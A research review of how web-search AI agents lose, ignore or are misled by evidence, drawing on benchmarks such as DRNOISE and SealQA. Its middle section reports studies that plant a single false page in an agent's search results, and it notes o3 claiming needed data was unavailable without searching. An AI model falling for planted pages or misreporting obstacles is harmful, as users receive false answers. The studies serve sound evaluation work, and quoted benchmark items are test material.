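Differences in the instructions could explain part of the fall. In the test without tools, models were instructed to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. With search, the default instructions were to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that remembers a name, finds nothing to support it and leaves it out is following the search prompt. The published scores don't separate wrong answers from withheld ones. The two Kimi models had a different search prompt and fell to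 the lowest scores, so the default wording can't be the whole explanation.

The collection itself would also mislead almost anyone, because no remaining page supports the right answer and many pages match parts of the question. A person who knew nothing about the subject would score close to zero. We can't tell whether a person who half remembered the right answer would keep it, because the researchers never gave people this collection.

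Agents don't always abandon what they remember. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Claude Opus 5.5 often answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly from memory when its search tool could not answer them. Those questions are much easier than BrowseComp's, so the model was probably more confident in its answers.

A fairer test would give the same instructions with and without search, let agents offer an answer labelled as coming from memory, and count how often an agent named the right answer during its run and then rejected it. It might also help to use a collection like the one in *CORE* (2026), which sets a version of BrowseComp-Plus in about 553 million web documents that other researchers gathered independently of the benchmark. Removing the supporting pages from that collection would leave mostly ordinary pages, although it would be hard to be sure that every supporting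 page was gone.

None of this tests the most worrying case, in which a model firmly believes something false and then reads pages that contradict it. To test that, researchers could pick questions that a model confidently gets wrong without tools, give it pages that state the correct answer, and measure how often it changes its answer.

### Questions too recent to remember

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions to prevent agents from answering from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. These facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and exclude famous events. Checkers discarded a question if older pages were enough to answer it, or if any of three annotators solved it within 30 minutes.

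Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, GPT-5.4 did best at 43.2%, down from 72.1% on BrowseComp. Scores fell by 25 to 40 points according to the paper's summary, but by 13.8 to 35.8 points in its detailed results for 11 models, with an average of about 29.

The table covers the six models that were also tested with supporting pages removed. In the first two columns, a question counts as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. The other columns show the average of the four attempts.

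| Model | No tools | Supporting pages removed | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
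| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax M2.5 answered far more questions without tools than any other model, but it fell only about 3 points more than the average for the other five. If losing remembered answers caused most of the fall, the difference should have been larger. Six models are too few to be sure, and the comparison misses other ways knowledge can help. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer may still know which organisation would publish it.

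Human results support the paper's interpretation more strongly. A separate group of annotators tried questions from both benchmarks, using only web search and spending at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem harder to research, at least for people. The 11 models' average score was about 34 points above the human rate on BrowseComp but only about 5 points above it on LiveBrowseComp. A natural explanation is that the models' lead on BrowseComp came from broad knowledge, which helps less when the facts are new.

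Some of the models' drop in performance could also come from pages they couldn't find or open. People use an ordinary browser, which may handle new pages and searchable databases better than an agent's page reader does.

The paper also overstates how much the rankings changed. It says scores on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance, but the rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. Between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, it is 0.87. BrowseComp is still a reasonable guide to how models rank at search, even though its scores exaggerate their ability.

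### A world that no model can remember

In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ruled out answers from memory more completely by inventing the facts. Their 1,608 questions are about made-up future events involving real people, teams and companies. One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gives more playing time to the young players it signs from the other club in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. Each question has a list of invented facts that together determine the answer.

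A language model simulates the search engine and writes four results for every query. When a query is for a single fact on the list, at least one result contains that fact. By design, a query for several things at once returns only vague commentary.

Models answered 67% to 91% of the questions correctly when given all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to search without advice. GPT-5 scored 33% and found an average of only 19% of the facts it needed. Advice on writing simple queries raised Qwen3-32B's score from 18% to 27% and that of Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch from 7% to 19%, still far below the scores of models given all the facts.

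Chen, Shen and colleagues identify two main problems. The agents wrote poor queries and didn't learn from the ones that worked, and they often answered before they had enough evidence. Both problems can occur without a false memory or a misleading page, so an agent can score low on unfamiliar questions, including LiveBrowseComp's, just because it searches badly.

The low scores may exaggerate how badly agents search the real web, where a query about two clubs can easily lead to a page that covers both. Now that the 2026/27 season has begun, newer models may also know real facts that conflict with the invented ones.

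### Have agents become harder to fool?

In *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*, the software developer Simon Willison thought that o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro might be the first models to cross a "gullibility-resistance threshold" (Willison, April 2025). He blamed the failures of earlier search tools largely on the amount of junk on the web, and his hunch was that judging search results takes a strong reasoning model. He had used o3 and o4-mini with search for about a week and had not yet spotted a hallucination.

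Deep Research Bench reports that o3 made this kind of mistake. When asked for the highest-quality figure available for a statistic, o3 immediately accepted a poor one, although its second search result was a clearly better source. In another run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided that a document was the original source of a claim, even though a little thought about the organisation behind it would have ruled that out.

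The team estimated that agents wrongly accepting something as a solution caused perhaps 5–10% of the top models' failures. Some of these mistakes had nothing to do with poor sources, so the share due to gullibility is smaller. The estimate is an impression from reading traces, because the team's automated audit gave no rate for gullibility.

The two accounts mostly agree. Bosse and colleagues also found these errors notably less common than in older or smaller models. Willison was right that the models had improved, but users still needed to check o3's sources.

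### Adding one false page

Later tests added a single false page to a collection that still contained the truth, to measure directly how easily agents are misled. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles in total, removed questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory, and then put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results.

*DRNOISE* (2026) added invented business records to BrowseComp-Plus. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer, Brindle Components, but the agent has to combine several documents to reach it. A false page, written as a short trade review, names a different supplier outright. The table shows accuracy with and without the false page.

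| Test | Model | Without the false page | With the false page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Invented web | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Invented web | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Invented web | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| Business records | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| Business records | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Business records | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Business records | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

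Reasoning models kept slightly more of their accuracy on the invented web than GPT-4o, the one earlier model in the table. GPT-4o kept 14% of its original accuracy, while o1, GPT-5 and o3 kept 22%, 28% and 35%. But all four lost most of their accuracy, and the newer models in the business test were no safer.

Human searchers with the same tools as the agents did far better, scoring 98% on the invented web without the false article and 93% with it. So a searcher can tell that the article is false when, unlike in the earlier test, the true pages are still available. Shah and Ozgur used a small sample from one world, though, and told participants that the world was synthetic, which may have made them more suspicious.

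### Why one page is enough

Agents usually find some of the truth and stop searching too soon. With the false page present, GPT-5.4 retrieved it and at least one true record in all 100 business tasks. But it made only 4.5 searches per task, compared with 7.1 without the page, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks, compared with 45. On the invented web, GPT-5 made about the same number of tool calls with and without the false article, so it did not search more when sources conflicted.

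In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly when it was given all the records along with the false page, so it can usually reject the false claim once it has the evidence. In a few of the runs that the paper examined closely, however, the agent had already retrieved records that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway.

GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer less often when the source was visibly weak, but still far too often. Of the tasks it had previously solved, it switched on 84% when the claim came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post that hedged the claim.

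Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents may treat a high search ranking as a sign of reliability, but they tested only the top position. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ranking and additional misleading documents after the first had little influence on whether agents adopted a false conclusion. The source's authority and style mattered more. They tested two open research systems and Google's Gemini Deep Research, so the difference between the two studies' results could come from the agents.

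These experiments show how badly one page can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In the business test, the page that states an answer directly is always wrong, whereas a real audit report is usually right, so trusting it is often sensible. Because the facts are invented, agents also cannot check them against what they already know. On a familiar subject, a model's own knowledge may help it notice false claims, so some reliance on memory is desirable.

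### Getting agents to check

A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on the business tasks from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two prompts that specifically told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. Those prompts were tailored to the kind of false page used in these tasks, so they would probably help less against other kinds.

Zhu and colleagues report that agents could adopt false conclusions from misleading documents during a long run, even though the models consistently recognised those documents as misleading when asked to verify them. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the agent's working notes, and again when the agent writes the report.

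For the chess question, a user could ask the agent to calculate the total from the monthly posts and check any ready-made total against that sum.

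## How do agents lose track of what they have found?

An agent can lose a finding in four ways. Truncating or summarizing the context can remove it, the agent can overlook it while it is still there, an early finding can displace a better one, and an early mistake can become the basis for later steps. Larger context windows reduce the need to truncate and summarize, but agents still lose track of findings. On hard searches, several models from 2025 and 2026 did better when the scaffold kept the context short than when it kept everything.

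In the Deep Research Bench audit, forgetting was the failure most strongly linked to low scores, but the audit didn't separate these causes.

### One fact in a ten-step run

Suppose the chess question covers only January to June. The agent searches at step 1 and opens the March post at step 2. The post lists 40 closed accounts of titled players, 9 of them belonging to International Masters or Grandmasters. The agent opens the other five posts at steps 3 to 7, looks for corrections at step 8, adds up the figures at step 9 and writes the report at step 10. The table uses invented figures to show four ways the agent could lose the 9.

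| What goes wrong | During the run | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| A summary drops the fact | After step 7, the scaffold replaces the posts with a summary that has "March: 40 titled players" but not the 9 | The total includes 40 for March |
| The agent overlooks the fact | The March post is still in the context at step 9, but the agent adds up only five months | March is missing from the total |
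| An early finding crowds out a later one | Step 8 turns up a correction from 9 to 11, and the agent keeps the 9 | The March figure is out of date |
| An error becomes a premise | The agent misreads 9 as 90 at step 2, and at step 8 it searches for the cause of a March surge | The total is 81 too high, and a paragraph explains a surge that never happened |

If the March figure is missing, a reader can't tell whether a summary dropped it or the agent overlooked it. A trace can show which happened only if it records what was in the model's context at step 9, as well as which pages the agent opened.

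### Facts that a summary drops

Most scaffolds shorten a long context by having a model summarise it, which developers call compaction. When the context passes a set length, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise progress, key observations and next steps, then starts a new context with the original question and the summary. When that context fills up, the model summarises the old summary along with everything since, as *RECAP* (2026) describes, so a detail left out of any one summary is missing from later contexts unless the agent finds it again.

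No summary is guaranteed to keep everything the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) argues formally that if two histories produce the same summary, an agent that sees only the summary can't answer any question on which they differ. For example, the summary "40 titled players in March" fits both a post that lists 9 International Masters and Grandmasters and one that lists 19.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the damage as follows:

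1. They chose 79 BrowseComp questions that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered correctly in three runs out of three, and took one run for each.
2. They cut each run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
3. Each of 12 models summarised everything before the cut to about 10% of its original length.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 continued from each summary, with no more actions than the original run had left.

The agent then answered only 43% of the questions correctly on average. Summaries by Claude Opus 5 gave the best result, 62.0%, followed by those of Gemini 3.8 Flash (57.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (51.9%). Later cuts did more harm, with average success falling from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest. On coding tasks, average success instead rose from 64.0% at the earliest cut to 86.1% at the latest. A search agent's findings usually exist only in its context, whereas a coding agent's edits stay in the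 files whatever the summary leaves out, which probably explains part of the difference.

This test is harsher than ordinary use. The full search histories averaged about 35,000 tokens, short enough for a current model to keep in full. A late cut also leaves the agent few actions for finding lost facts again. Among runs cut at the same point, Chen and colleagues found no significant link between the number of actions left and success, but they had about 26 questions per cut and could easily have missed a link.

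*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses when agents weren't held to the length of an earlier run. On FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.2% with their full histories. Summarising whenever the context passed a limit of between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens lowered these scores by 1.3 to 3.7 points. An agent can apparently recover most of what a summary drops if it has enough steps left.

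Recovery takes time, though. Among the failed runs in *CompAct-Bench*, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. In a more extreme case from *T1* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, a settings error made 98.3% of full summaries fail. This left the agents with a short fragment of their history, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

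A summary can also keep a fact but drop a qualification. "March: 9, not yet checked for corrections" might become "March: 9". Chen and colleagues found that the summary had presented something tentative as settled in 57% of the failed runs that ended early, and in 46% of those that ran out of actions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes another kind of task, in which a user asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, so the agent sent every title it had found. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, an agent can't detect such errors from the summary alone.

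### Facts that stay in the context but go unused

Agents often have a useful page in their search results and never open it. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on BrowseComp-Plus, where the supporting pages for every question are known. The agent answered correctly in 61.8% of the runs where a key page appeared in the results, and in 86.7% of the runs where it opened one. The paper's figures imply that a key page appeared in about 93% of all runs but that the agent opened one in only about 63%.

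An agent may open the right page partly because the question was easy, so a comparison of tools provides more direct evidence. Giving gpt-oss-120b a tool for finding exact words within a page raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 62.2% and reduced its token use. So some of its failures came from not finding the relevant passage in a page it could already open.

In one run in *CompAct-Bench*, the agent left a clue unused for more than 140 steps. The question was about a critic whom an academic had described as a gift to the world. At step 3, the search results included an obituary of the novelist Chinua Achebe that contained those words, and at step 22 they included the article the question asked about. The agent opened neither and tried about fifty other critics. At step 145 it still had no candidate, and it found the answer 49 steps later.

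Summarising helped here. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted both overlooked results, and an agent working from it confirmed the answer in three steps. Most of the other summaries didn't mention the article, but agents working from them still usually found it faster than the original run had, perhaps because their context no longer contained hundreds of useless search results.

Zhan and colleagues tried to measure neglected evidence across whole runs in DeepHalluBench. Their software groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. A cluster counts as used if any of its passages supports a claim the agent made. Each ignored cluster adds a penalty:

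penalty = passages in the cluster × less relevant clusters that the agent used ÷ the cluster's rank

If an agent ignores the second most relevant cluster, which has three passages, and uses four clusters that rank below it, the penalty is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6. The neglect score in the table is the sum of these penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. The other columns cover only the most relevant quarter of the clusters in each run.

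| Agent | Neglect score | Small clusters ignored | Large clusters ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.10 | 50.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini | 0.28 | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| OpenAI | 0.31 | 60.9% | 48.5% |
| Perplexity | 0.39 | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Grok | 0.48 | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| All six | – | 83.6% | 74.4% |

Every agent ignored small clusters more often than large ones of similar relevance. Zhan and colleagues call this "homogeneity bias" and conclude that agents prefer evidence that many pages repeat.

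The counting method could produce this result without any such preference. A cluster counts as used if the agent draws on any of its passages, so larger clusters have more chances to count. If an agent ignored each passage independently 83.6% of the time, it would ignore both passages of a two-passage cluster about 70% of the time (0.836² ≈ 0.70). The gap between those two rates is already wider than the reported one. Passages in a cluster aren't really independent, so this calculation doesn't disprove the bias, but a fair test would have to account for the number of passages in each cluster.

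Whatever the cause, a fact that appears on only one page is more likely to be lost. That matters for the chess question, because each month's figure may appear in a single post. But ignoring a cluster isn't always a mistake, because no report can use everything. Even the agent with the best neglect score ignored over 40% of the large, relevant clusters.

### Early findings that crowd out later ones

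In DeepHalluBench, agents used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run than of those they retrieved early. They also tended to neglect more information in the later stages, even when the best pages from those stages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the "anchor effect" and suggest that agents may stop attending to new information once early findings fill their context.

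Another explanation is that agents often use later searches to check what they already know. The relevance score compares a page with the question, not with what the agent has already read, so a later page can score as highly relevant and add nothing new.

The team also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and ran it on 20 of the questions. The figure for early use only moved from 38.9% to 39.4%, so the stronger model didn't remove the pattern. But if this figure is the share of used evidence that came from the first third of a run, it is only slightly above the 33% that even use would give.

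A direct test would be to give an agent the same pages in different orders. An agent that understood the correction would use 11 in either order. If it used 9 when the original March post came last and 11 when the correction came last, the order of the pages would matter more than their content.

### Errors that become premises

Agents seldom base an action on an earlier unsupported claim. In DeepHalluBench, such actions made up 0.2% (Perplexity) to 1.8% (Qwen) of all actions. Yet Zhan and colleagues consider a "domino effect", in which one error leads to others, one of the main reasons agents fail. They report that in Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, over 57% of the errors that start these chains occur in the first third of the run.

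These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The 57% describes when chains begin, not how many errors begin one. The chains also include claims that follow from earlier false claims, whereas the low rates cover only actions. If the final report repeats a false claim from an interim summary, the repetition may count as a link in a chain even if the claim led to no further action.

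The timing is also close to what chance would produce. The error that starts a chain has to come before the errors that follow it. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one is in the first third about 56% of the time:

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

So the 57% is weak evidence that early errors are especially likely to spread. Salesforce's agent, the only other one with enough visible detail for this analysis, started fewer chains early and made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

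Even a low rate per action can matter over a whole run. The runs the team checked by hand had about 155 actions each. At that length, rates of 0.2% to 1.8% would mean 0.3 to 2.8 affected actions per run, and a single one could lead the agent to search for a March surge that never happened. The study doesn't show how often these actions change the final answer.

### Does accuracy fall as the context grows?

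In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and found that accuracy dropped sharply in longer runs. "Context rot" means that a model performs worse as its context gets longer. Wrong answers in short runs tended to be confident, but in long runs the agents more often gave up, long before the context window was full, or gave an answer that they had marked as doubtful in their own reasoning.

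Hard questions also lead to long runs, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that length does harm. But agents ended runs this way even on questions they usually got right. They also did so more often in longer runs than in shorter ones with a similar share of failed attempts.

Telling the agents to keep searching barely helped. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, the share of runs that ended with the agent giving up or giving a doubtful wrong answer fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%. When the scaffold instead summarised the context every time it reached 32,000 tokens, that share fell to 2.4%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%.

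The summaries also led the agent to make 58 tool calls per run instead of 22, and the extra searching probably accounts for part of the gain. With the summaries, 38% of runs reached the limit on turns or context without giving an answer. A shorter context isn't always better, since summarising at 64,000 tokens gave almost the same accuracy (45.0%) with 42 calls and less than half as many unfinished runs.

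### Four ways to manage the context

Xia and colleagues compared several methods on 100 BrowseComp questions, repeating each test five times. The table shows the main methods for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. "Unfinished" means the run gave no answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5: correct | Tool calls | Unfinished | GLM-4.7: correct | Tool calls | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 22 | 0% | 33.8% | 28 | 0% |
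| Summarise at a set length | 46.6% | 58 | 38% | 49.0% | 63 | 42% |
| Delete all tool results except the last | 44.6% | 41 | 17% | 46.0% | 46 | 10% |
| Keep the latest three turns, delete older tool results and summarise if needed | 48.2% | 47 | 18% | 44.6% | 50 | 13% |
| Give subtasks to subagents | 54.0% | 57 | 30% | 44.0% | 66 | 43% |

Every method was at least 9 points more accurate than keeping everything. Differences of two or three points between the methods could be due to chance, since accuracy often varied by that much between repeated runs.

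**Periodic summaries** are simple to add to an existing agent, but their quality depends on what they keep. Belcak and colleagues got the best results from summaries written as a brief for the remaining work instead of a history. These contained the exact task, the agent's current activity and next steps, the conditions for finishing, and any facts or links it would need. *Prune the Summary* warns, however, that plans and decisions in a summary can mislead the agent, and proposes deleting entries that have no basis in tool results or the previous summary. A compromise would be to keep the plan but label it as a plan.

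When an agent summarises can matter too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a BrowseComp run in which a fixed-interval summary erased four verified facts, leaving the model to guess. But Xia and colleagues found that, on average, it made little difference whether the agent summarised at a set length, after ten turns, or when it seemed to be struggling.

**Folding** removes the details of a subtask once the agent has finished it. For the chess question, the agent could open a branch for March, search and read there, and return "9, from the March post" with the link. The scaffold then removes the branch's searches and pages from the main context, so the agent loses the figure if the branch returns only "March done".

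*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) reports that its agent scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with an active context of 32,000 tokens, better than agents that used 327,000. Training the model to use folding well, through reinforcement learning, accounted for 20 points of that score. In *AgentFold* (2025), folding kept the context at around 7,000 tokens, whereas a plain ReAct agent's context grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

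**Subagents** work similarly. The main agent gives a subtask to another agent, which has its own context and returns only a short result. The folding agent that Xia and colleagues tested worked this way, so the two methods overlap. That agent was the best method for Qwen3.5 and for GLM-5.0, where it raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 44.6% to 60.0%. With GLM-4.7, its average score across three benchmarks was among the lowest. Xia and colleagues conclude that subagents suit stronger models, but three models are weak evidence for that rule, and GLM-4.7 was only slightly weaker than Qwen3.5 when neither used context management. Subagents can also return findings without their sources, which was one cause of bad citations in AI-Q.

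**External notes** keep findings outside the context. After each round of research, the agent writes down its findings, current hypotheses and open questions, and the scaffold keeps only the current step in the active context. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compared 12 strategies, including summaries and deletion, and found that this worked best. Like summaries, notes can omit something important if the agent doesn't recognise that it is worth recording. A scaffold can reduce this risk by also saving the full pages and letting the agent search them. An agent that had noted only the 40 could then go back for the 9, if it realised that it needed the 9.

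Running the same search several times is an alternative to managing the context. Xia and colleagues ran the plain Qwen3.5 agent eight times per question, discarded runs in which the agent ended in doubt or gave up, and took the most common remaining answer. Accuracy on BrowseComp was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% without discarding any runs. The higher figure beats every single-run method in the table, but eight runs need about 170 tool calls, three times as many as the subagents used.

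### Have larger context windows solved the problem?

Larger context windows have made agents less likely to run out of space, but no less likely to lose track of what they have found. *Lost in the Maze* (October 2025) described search agents that filled their windows with irrelevant material and had to stop early. In tests by Xia and colleagues, by contrast, no plain BrowseComp run ended without an answer because it hit a context or turn limit. The agents stopped on their own, so more room would not have changed how those runs ended. For this reason, scaffolds now often summarise long before the window is full, as *Slipstream* (2026) explains.

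Using more context doesn't make an agent more accurate. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on BrowseComp-Plus. Accuracy closely followed the share of relevant pages each agent retrieved, but had no clear relationship with the amount of context it used. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly with the smallest average context of any agent, about 73,000 tokens.

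GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, has a context window of about a million tokens. Belcak and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks with long documents, either putting the whole input in the context or storing it in files that the model could search. The model scored higher with file search on all seven, by 1 to 31 points. A few inputs were too long even for this window, which may explain some of the gain. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by up to 40 points, but its window holds only 200,000 tokens, so many more of the inputs wouldn't have fit.

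On FRAMES, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with its full history than with summaries. A large context window is useful when a fairly short run can fit in it without being summarised. For longer runs, Belcak and colleagues suggest saving every message and letting the agent look up what it needs, though they tested this kind of lookup on documents, not on an agent's own history.

These results don't show how the strongest closed models behave when a web search runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Xia and colleagues left those models out because developers usually encrypt their reasoning, so the method used on open models to tell confident wrong answers from doubtful ones wouldn't work.

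## Does longer planning and reasoning give better research?

Longer planning and reasoning don't reliably improve web research. More searching helps when an agent would otherwise stop before finding the evidence, but thinking longer about the same pages often uses more compute without improving accuracy much.

### Four kinds of extra effort

A long chain of thought, many searches, a detailed plan and a long report can all make an agent look thorough. An agent can increase any one of them without the others, and doing so may or may not improve the research.

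| What increases | Useful in the chess example | Useless in the chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of thought | Working out that there is probably one post per month | Going over the March post again |
| Number of searches | Finding the September post | Rewording a query for an annual total that does not exist |
| Detail of the plan | Listing the twelve months to check | Fixing ten queries before seeing any page |
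| Length of the report | Adding the monthly figures, with links | Adding a history of cheating in chess |

The effort setting on many reasoning models changes several things at once. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), the small model gpt-oss-20b made about 2 searches per question at low effort and over 26 at high effort, so any gain might come from the extra searches. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from the information they have, and a larger share on retrieving, interpreting and checking information.

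Reducing a model's reasoning can increase the work it takes to finish a task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings for eight models on mathematics, science and coding. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made these tasks more than four times as expensive.

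### Long runs and early stopping

In Deep Research Bench, longer runs did not generally score higher. Most runs took between 1 and 10 minutes, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were faster than average while scoring near the top on most types of task. These results compare different models, some of which run faster than others, so they don't show whether a given model would do better with more time.

Bosse and colleagues found that agents often stopped too soon, ending the task at the earliest opportunity. This was especially common with o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In one run, o3 returned a guess without searching, along with a claim that the data it needed was not available. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro was looking for the best result achieved with a technology. It ran a few searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top number, which was wrong. On tasks with a single answer, the agents did not cross-check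 sources without being prompted. A prompt that asked for thoroughness might have reduced the problem.

A newer model also stops early at high effort. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer them towards worse products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest searches, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when a better one was further down.

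More searches help little if the queries are bad. Besides the overlong quoted queries that returned nothing, Bosse and colleagues saw queries that stuck too closely to the task's wording, and single queries for several things that were probably on separate pages.

A longer report doesn't mean better research either. FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research* (2025) describes the reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep research products as impressive at first sight but sometimes hard to parse. Perplexity's and OpenAI's ordinary search products scored noticeably higher than their deep research products. Google's deep research product scored higher than Gemini with ordinary search, and Anthropic's two products scored about the same. Most of the tasks had short, checkable answers, so the results don't show which product gives a better introduction to an unfamiliar subject.

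### When to persist and when to change course

FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes two opposite failures. In one test, the agents had to find the original source of a claim in SecurityWeek that the United States needs over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. SecurityWeek credited the website CyberSeek. OpenAI's deep research product tried to read an interactive map on that site and apparently failed several times. It mentioned job-posting data from the company Lightcast, but gave up without following this lead and named the wrong source. Perplexity's product kept going and traced the claim to Lightcast's data.

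On the question about Britain's excess deaths, Perplexity's product ran essentially the same search six times, although it had identified other approaches. The answer was in a dataset from Our World in Data. OpenAI's product also struggled with the question.

Whether an agent should persist or change course depends on whether its recent steps have turned up anything new. OpenAI's agent had an unused lead, and a rule to persist might have led it to Lightcast. The same rule would have encouraged Perplexity's agent to run a failed search a seventh time. A rule to change course after a failure might have sent Perplexity's agent to the dataset, but it could also make an agent abandon a promising lead because one page won't load.

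Two anecdotes can't show how common either failure is, but a larger comparison found the same conflict. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* describes Kimi K2.6 as often jumping to new angles and GLM 5.1 as settling on a candidate and checking it. Of 830 questions, GLM alone was right on 109 and Kimi alone on 68.

For one question, the agent had to identify the author of a 2020 article. GLM narrowed down the clues and found the author in 19 rounds of searching, while Kimi tried 54 new angles over 90 rounds without success. For another, the agent had to work out which US state was being described and name its bird. Kimi went through candidate states until it reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM misread a clue about a border, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away the clues that didn't fit. Telling the models to change course more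 often would probably have helped GLM with the bird but made Kimi's search for the author even worse.

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a controller that scores how useful the evidence from each search is during training. If the score stays below a threshold for a set number of searches in a row, the controller tells the agent to stop. If the agent tries to finish while its searches are still producing useful evidence, the controller can tell it to take one more step. The stop instruction would have cut short Perplexity's repeated searches, but neither instruction would have pointed it to the dataset, so an agent also needs the option of trying a different method.

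### SealQA: questions that search makes harder

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions for which search results conflict, mislead or don't help. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. Most results point to their 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

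Six researchers spent over eight months building the benchmark. At least two reviewers checked each question before an expert approved it. The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard adds other difficult questions that didn't meet that standard, for a total of 254.

The table shows accuracy with and without search. The reasoning models ran at high effort where they had such a setting.

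| Model | Kind | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Earlier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Earlier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 3.6% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | – | 4.5% | – | 19.3% |
| o3 | Reasoning | – | 14.4% | – | 32.7% |
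| GPT-5 mini | Reasoning | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |

The zeros for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the way Pham and colleagues chose the questions, so Seal-0 can't fairly compare earlier models with reasoning models. The GPT-5 scores may be too high, because the team tested those models after publishing the benchmark, and the models could have found it online.

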